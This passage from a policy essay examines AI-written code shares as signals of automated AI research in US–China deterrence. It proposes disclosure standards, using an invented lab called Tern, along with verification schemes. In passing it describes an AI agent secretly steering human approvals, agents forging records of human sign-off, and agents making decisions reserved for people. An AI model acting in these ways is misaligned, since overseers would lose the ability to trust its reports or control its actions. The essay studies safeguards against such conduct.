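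No trigger level would work well, even if the reports were honest. A trigger at 90% of merged code would have gone off at Anthropic by November 2026, although the company judged in August that AI had done none of its research with full autonomy. A trigger at 99% would avoid that false alarm, but machine-generated files and gaps in attribution could keep a fully automated laboratory below 99% indefinitely.

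MIRI also warns of "salami slicing", in which a state advances in steps too small to justify a response. Besides advancing its research in small steps, a laboratory can hide growth in its code share by narrowing its definition of AI-written code a little each quarter.

Announcing the trigger would also be dangerous. A leader who publicly promised to respond at 95% would be doing what Fearon calls tying hands. In his model, this works better on average than sinking costs but creates a greater risk of war. Here the promise would depend on a number that a marketing department in another country could change. If a company rounded 94.6% up to 95% for an earnings call, the leader would have to attack a laboratory that people still ran or back down in public.

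Hendrycks and Khoja reply to critics that deterrence doesn't need precise red lines. They point out that American generals have suggested a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and that no rival has tested exactly where that line is. They recommend combining some ambiguity with continuing talks about how each side would react to particular developments. This is a reasonable defence of the wider proposal, but it weakens the case for a code-share trigger, whose main attraction is precision. A state that accepts ambiguity can watch for fully automated research directly, using whatever evidence it has.

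### As grounds for requesting consultation

The same evidence is much more useful when a false alarm leads only to a meeting. If failing to ask about a fully automated laboratory is 100 times as bad as asking an unnecessary question, a state should ask whenever it sees more than about a 1% chance of full automation. The 7% from the earlier example is well above that.

Strictly, the analyst's 5% estimate from before hearing any claim also justifies asking. A state with that belief should be asking regularly anyway, and Kelly and colleagues argue in their title that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". The published figure provides an occasion to ask. A diplomat can ask about a number in a company's blog post without accusing anyone or revealing what their own intelligence services know. The diplomat can also ask specific questions, such as whether the increase since spring came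 from a change in the work or in how it was counted, and whether people still approve each training run.

Consultation also undermines the figure less than a threat of sabotage does. In the two-audience example, a heavily automated laboratory gained 10 from customers who believed the truth. If a high figure also led to awkward questions that reduced this gain by 5, the laboratory would still be better off telling the truth. A lightly automated laboratory that told the truth would lose 2 by disappointing customers but gain 5 by avoiding those questions. Both laboratories would benefit from telling the truth, so the figure can remain informative.

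The new US–China dialogue is an obvious place for such questions, since the two sides already plan to discuss how they test models. The alert channel is less suitable because officials designed it for serious incidents, and a laboratory that gradually hands its research to AI may never have such an incident.

There are two practical obstacles. First, the American government may not know the answer, and a company could refuse to help, or help only if its secrets were kept out of the reply. Second, Beijing would ask nearly all the questions, because American companies publish code shares and Chinese laboratories have not published comparable ones. Washington therefore has little reason to accept the procedure.

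A wider clause, under which either side could ask for consultation after any public statement that suggests a large step towards automated research, would be fairer. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Washington could reasonably ask what Zhipu means by "fully self-training". The Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned in November that AI could threaten human survival in an "intelligence explosion", which suggests that some people in Beijing would understand the reason for the question.

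Private answers may become more useful if the figures are ever audited. *Lobbying with two audiences* finds that when a speaker can prove its claims, it may be willing to reveal everything to each of two audiences in private but not to both in public. A laboratory might therefore show a foreign government an audited figure that it would not publish.

### As one input to intelligence analysis

Code share is most useful to an analyst who has other evidence. Suppose an analyst has found two signs of full automation at a laboratory. It has stopped hiring researchers, which is three times as likely if the laboratory is fully automated, and its agents run through the night without human messages, which is four times as likely. If the signs are independent, they raise the analyst's estimated probability of full automation from 5% to 39%. A claim that AI writes 90% or more of the code, which is 1.5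 times as likely from a fully automated laboratory, then raises it to 49%, a gain of ten points compared with two if the claim were the only evidence.

Four independent claims of this strength would raise an analyst's belief from 5% to 21%. Four announcements from one company would raise it much less. They are closer to one claim than to four, because they share the same counting method and the same incentive to impress customers.

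An analyst can learn more from trends than from levels. If a company always overstates its share by about the same amount, the error largely disappears when the analyst subtracts one year's figure from the next. Google may have changed how it counts between its 2024 figure of 25% and its April 2026 figure of 75%, so the exact slope is unreliable. An analyst could still safely conclude that Google was handing much more of its coding to AI, and that it was worth finding out what had happened to the rest of its research.

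Google published the first of those numbers just over four months before *Superintelligence Strategy* proposed the deterrence regime, and no government had tied a threshold to any of them. This makes them hard to dismiss as attempts to deceive a rival. They may well be sales talk, but an analyst can allow for that because the direction of the bias is known. The argument is weaker for Anthropic's recent figures, which the company publishes partly to influence policy.

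The high figures a company published earlier would also limit what it could credibly report later. Suppose a laboratory reported 90% in 2026 and 55% in 2028, just after two governments had agreed on a threshold of 60%. Its engineers are very unlikely to have gone back to writing that much code by hand, so an analyst could ignore the 55% and treat the fall as evidence that the laboratory had something to hide.

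A company that has published regularly also reveals something when it stops. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had vanished from Western journals, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans and British were probably working on a bomb. A laboratory that dropped its code share from its announcements might just have found a better statistic to advertise, so the analyst would need to check whether it had also cut back its other disclosures about its research.

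Contradictions between statements can be just as informative. Outsiders learned what each figure covered, and that the company's attribution has gaps, from the footnote in which Anthropic reconciled its leaders' 90% with its report's 80%. They would not have learned this from a single consistent number. Amodei's retreat to "many teams" also suggested that adoption within the company was uneven.

Analysts would learn the most from published code shares if nobody announced that a particular percentage would trigger a response. A government that wants to keep learning from these figures therefore has a reason to monitor them without publicity, and to base any threshold on something a laboratory can't change by rewording a definition.

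## What a more useful disclosure would contain

Two companies could publish comparable code shares if they followed the same counting rules. The table gives one possible set of rules and shows how an invented laboratory called Tern might apply them.

| Item | Rule | Tern's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Count added lines, ignoring blank lines and lines with only brackets or punctuation | 900,000 merged lines |
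| Stage | Count a line when it merges, and report how many lines are still in use 90 days later | From the previous quarter, 71% of AI lines and 78% of human lines are still in use |
| Repositories | Cover every repository that staff or agents can merge to, and name any omission | 412 covered, one omitted because of a customer contract |
| Excluded files | Leave out lock files, other tool-generated files, copied outside code and training data, and publish the number of lines removed | 130,000 lines removed |
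| Attribution | Credit a line to AI or a person if at least 80% of it matches what the logs show them writing, and call the rest "unknown" | Editing logs and records from three coding agents |
| Tested error rate | Try the method on lines whose author is known | It credits AI with 93% of AI lines and 3% of human lines |
| Period | Use calendar quarters | July to September 2026 |
| Definition | Number each version, and publish both the old and new figures for a year after any change | Version 1, unchanged since January 2026 |
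| Research code | Report it separately from product code, with a third figure for unmerged scripts | Given below |

Tern's figures for the quarter would look like this:

| Body of code | Lines counted | AI | People | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged product code | 600,000 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Merged research code | 300,000 | 90% | 6% | 4% |
| All merged code | 900,000 | 83% | 10% | 7% |
| Unmerged scripts that ran on the computing cluster | 500,000 | 96% | 1% | 3% |

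Code with gaps in its records goes in the "unknown" column so that it isn't counted as human work. If Tern's other labels are right, AI wrote between 83% and 90% of the merged code.

The error test narrows this down. Suppose some of Tern's engineers recorded their screens for a week, and the recordings confirmed that AI wrote 1,000 of the merged lines and people wrote another 1,000. The correction formula for classifiers also works here, and gives (83.3 − 3) ÷ (93 − 3) = 89%. The sampling error is nearly two percentage points either way, or more if the method tends to mislabel whole files.

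Scripts need a separate test because an agent often writes a script in one go, which makes its output easier to match than code that several people have revised. Applying the same formula to the scripts' 96% would give 103%, which is impossible.

Counting only scripts that ran on the cluster avoids most arguments about what a script is. The software that schedules jobs can save the code for each one, so Tern would have a complete list without including every command typed into a terminal. Tern would count a script once, even if a researcher ran it fifty times.

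Attribution would be the most expensive part for a company that has never kept such records. A shared format would help. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points to a standard for labelling AI-generated code that Cursor, a maker of coding tools, has proposed.

### Measures to publish alongside it

Nobody could tell from these figures alone who at Tern chose the experiments or how fast research was moving. Chan and colleagues propose fourteen measures of research automation and its effects, two of which would help determine the speed of research.

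A more useful disclosure would include how researchers spend their time. Software would classify what was on each researcher's screen into categories such as writing code, designing experiments, directing AI and reviewing its output. The company would then publish the average share of time spent on each.

A record of how researchers spent their time before coding agents would show how much of it went to coding, which Kwa had to assume. It is probably too late for Anthropic to measure this directly, but a laboratory that is only starting to use agents still could.

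Suppose Tern's researchers used to spend 16 hours of a 40-hour week writing code. They now spend 4 hours writing it and another 10 directing and reviewing agents. Coding still takes 14 hours, although AI writes nearly all the code. The researchers may be producing much more code in those hours, so an analyst would need to compare the time records with some measure of output. Time-tracking software would also miss any thinking that researchers do away from their screens.

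The other measure is the *capital share* of research spending:

capital share = computing costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100

As AI takes over work from people, the share of the research budget spent on computing (the capital share) should rise, and the share spent on salaries should fall. But the capital share also rises when a company pays for a larger training run. Suppose Tern's computing costs grow from $900 million to $1.9 billion while its other research costs grow from $300 million to $350 million. The capital share rises from 75% to 84%. If $800 million of the new computing went to one training run, the share without that run would be 76%, so nearly all of the increase came from a run that had little to do with automation. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest combining the capital share with a breakdown of how the company uses its computing power, including how much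 goes to running agents internally.

Both measures could miss the last stage of automation. Chan and colleagues warn that AI might do most research tasks while one human activity, such as choosing the overall direction, still limits the pace of research. If AI then took over that activity, research could accelerate sharply with only a small change in the measures.

Pistillo and colleagues concentrate on this last stage. They propose that companies report automation levels for each type of task and flag any line of research in which AI leads every task, to track who sets the direction of research. A company-wide average can hide these cases. If a laboratory has ten projects of equal size and AI leads all the work in two of them and none in the others, the average is 20%. The average is also 20% if AI leads a fifth of the work in every project, but then people are still closely involved in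 all ten.

They would also have companies report how much computing power agents can use for experiments without asking anyone. To show how much this matters, they cite an estimate from an interview with the AI researcher Noam Brown that a company staffed by the world's most brilliant people, but with a hundredth of the computing power, would probably make less progress than AI companies do today.

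The limit has to cover groups of agents as well as individual agents. An allowance of 100 chip-hours a week lets one agent run a single chip for about four days, but if 10,000 agents can pool their allowances, they can run about 6,000 chips all week. Large groups are a realistic concern, since GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* suggests that automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the thousands who now work on the most advanced AI.

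Pistillo and colleagues want each company to list the decisions it reserves for people. These might include starting a large training run, releasing a model or weakening the oversight of agents. Each company would also report any case in which an agent made a reserved decision anyway. Anthropic has said it is considering human approval for "certain decisions", but has not said which ones.

A person can approve a decision without really making it. In one trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, 86% of the time people chose the option their AI agent was secretly promoting. Some of them would presumably have chosen it anyway, but the result is a good reason not to take approvals at face value. Pistillo and colleagues suggest mixing deliberately flawed proposals with real ones and reporting how many of the flawed ones staff reject. This may be hard to do well because reserved decisions are rare.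 If staff rejected four out of five planted proposals, the true rejection rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 30% to over 99%.

The costs below are rough. For the first two measures, the collection costs follow Chan and colleagues' ratings of feasibility.

| Measure | Cost to collect | Cost to check |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | Moderate, mainly for software and for settling privacy concerns | High, because an inspector would need private activity logs |
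| Capital share | Low, because companies already keep the accounts | Low if the company rents its computing, higher if it owns the chips and sets its own internal prices |
| Automation levels by line of research | Moderate to high, because somebody has to grade many tasks | High, because graders can reasonably disagree |
| Computing power that agents may allocate | Low if the cluster already enforces limits | Moderate, because an inspector can compare the limits with job records |
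| Reserved decisions | Low for the list, higher for the planted proposals | High, because a written rule may not match what people do |

### What competitors could learn

AI companies will object that disclosing so much would help their competitors. Chan and colleagues agree that some of the information is sensitive, especially the breakdown of computing power, which a competitor could use to estimate a company's resources and how productively its researchers use them. If Tern revealed that it had moved a third of its research computing to agents, other laboratories could copy the decision without running the experiments behind it. That might also speed up the automation that governments worry about. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions to METR's study.

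The objection is much weaker for the other items. Google published its exact formula for code share in 2024 with no obvious harm to its business. A competitor would gain little from knowing that people at Tern approve every large training run. However, a detailed list of what agents are allowed to do could expose security weaknesses.

Chan and colleagues recommend reporting the sensitive items confidentially to governments, possibly combined into industry-wide totals. Such totals protect individual companies, but they can hide the company that a government most needs to notice. If AI leads all the research at one of five equally large laboratories and 25% at each of the others, the average is 40%, the same as if AI led 40% at all five. Governments would therefore need the separate figures, even if the public saw only the total.

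Companies could also publish after a delay. A six-month delay would make the details less useful to competitors, but six months would be too long for a government to wait, because almost all of Anthropic's AI-led research arose within that time.

### What American rules ask for

California has gone furthest towards requiring this kind of disclosure. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, but a company can do that without reporting any figures for automation.

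In November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency recommended stricter rules. The governor's press release about the recommendations, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists transparency into automated AI research, independent verification at every stage of a model's development, and power to cap recursive self-improvement. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the agency also recommended requiring companies to report something similar to Anthropic's automation levels, which would be much more useful to an analyst than another figure for the share of code written by AI.

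The press release describes recursive self-improvement as AI designing its own successor "without human input". A laboratory could argue that it falls outside this definition because one person signs off on each new model. A regulator enforcing a cap would then need to know how much that person decides, so the list of reserved decisions and the planted proposals would be directly relevant.

The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which led to the recommendations, also mentions a new law for certifying independent organisations with the expertise to review AI models. The reporting rules are still only proposals, but Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reported that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, had promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January.

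Neither of the two relevant bills in Congress had become law by early December. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced one of them, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. Pistillo and colleagues say it would require companies to produce safety frameworks and would give the commerce secretary emergency powers. Companies could report on research automation in those frameworks, but Pistillo and colleagues find that existing and proposed rules largely do not require specific information about it.

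Representative George Whitesides's bipartisan bill, which his office announced in August, aims to reduce the risk from superintelligent AI by monitoring systems that improve themselves. Its value as a warning would depend on how early the monitoring started. If it covered only systems that already improved themselves without human involvement, governments would learn little about earlier stages.

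The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September, is voluntary. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* adds that it leaves room for later federal legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An auditor working under the accord might examine research automation, but none of these commitments requires the companies to publish how much of the research AI does.

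Companies also have no common standard to report against. OpenAI uses the same list of research tasks as Anthropic, but it publishes how often its agents succeed at them rather than automation levels, so the two companies' results can't be compared directly. Pistillo and colleagues want the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) to set up a task force that would quickly write a first standard. Companies could then report confidentially to the government, publicly in their safety reports, or both.

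### What a rival state would need

Even if American law required all of this, Chinese officials would have little reason to believe a report just because an American auditor had approved it, and American officials would be just as wary of a Chinese report. A government that feared sabotage might even help its laboratories understate their automation.

An inspector would first have to establish that the report covered the whole laboratory. Tern could report accurately on 412 repositories while its agents did the most important research in another one that nobody had mentioned. The inspector might never find that repository by looking for code, but could check how the laboratory used its computing power. If Tern's chips ran for 10 million hours in a quarter and the declared jobs accounted for only 7 million, the inspector could ask what the other 3 million were used for. The inspector would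 need access to the data centres and their job records. This check wouldn't reveal a secret data centre, which intelligence agencies would have to look for through evidence such as satellite images and records of chip sales.

The inspector would also need to know that the records were genuine, and AI has made records much easier to forge. An agent could quickly produce a year of plausible messages in which people discuss and approve experiments. Tern could make later forgery detectable by giving the inspector a *hash* of its records every day. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the code. If somebody rewrote an approval from March, the file would no longer match the hash from March.

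A hash offers no protection against a record that was false from the start. The inspector would therefore need to watch some approvals and question the people who made them, with little warning to the company. The sample could be fairly small. If 5% of a large number of approvals were fake, a random check of 60 would include at least one fake about 95% of the time. Recognising a fake would be harder, particularly if a real person had clicked "approve" without reading the proposal.

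Both states would have to trust the inspector. METR studied Anthropic at the company's invitation and let it redact the results, and a rival state would be unlikely to accept either condition. China would also be unlikely to trust an organisation that California had certified. Argentina and Brazil faced a similar problem with their nuclear programmes, and in 1991 they created a joint agency that sends inspectors from each country to the other's sites. The United States and China could try something similar, but inspectors who knew enough to assess an AI laboratory would also be able to identify valuable secrets to steal.

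Existing arms control agreements offer some ways to protect secrets. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state facing a challenge inspection may cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to show that it is complying. An AI laboratory could also cover its equipment, but logging off its computers would prevent a useful inspection, because almost everything inspectors would need to examine is on them.

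Both sides might do better to agree on a program that calculates the figures inside the laboratory. Each side would read the program's code beforehand, the inspector would choose which records it processed, and only a few totals would leave the building. The hashes would help show that the program had used the original records.

This arrangement would protect research methods better than it would protect the laboratory itself. To check that the report was complete, the inspector would need to know where the data centres were and roughly what each one was doing. A state considering sabotage could use the same information to choose targets. The two governments could reduce the risk by first testing the method on records from a retired model, which would show whether the checks worked without revealing where current research was taking place.
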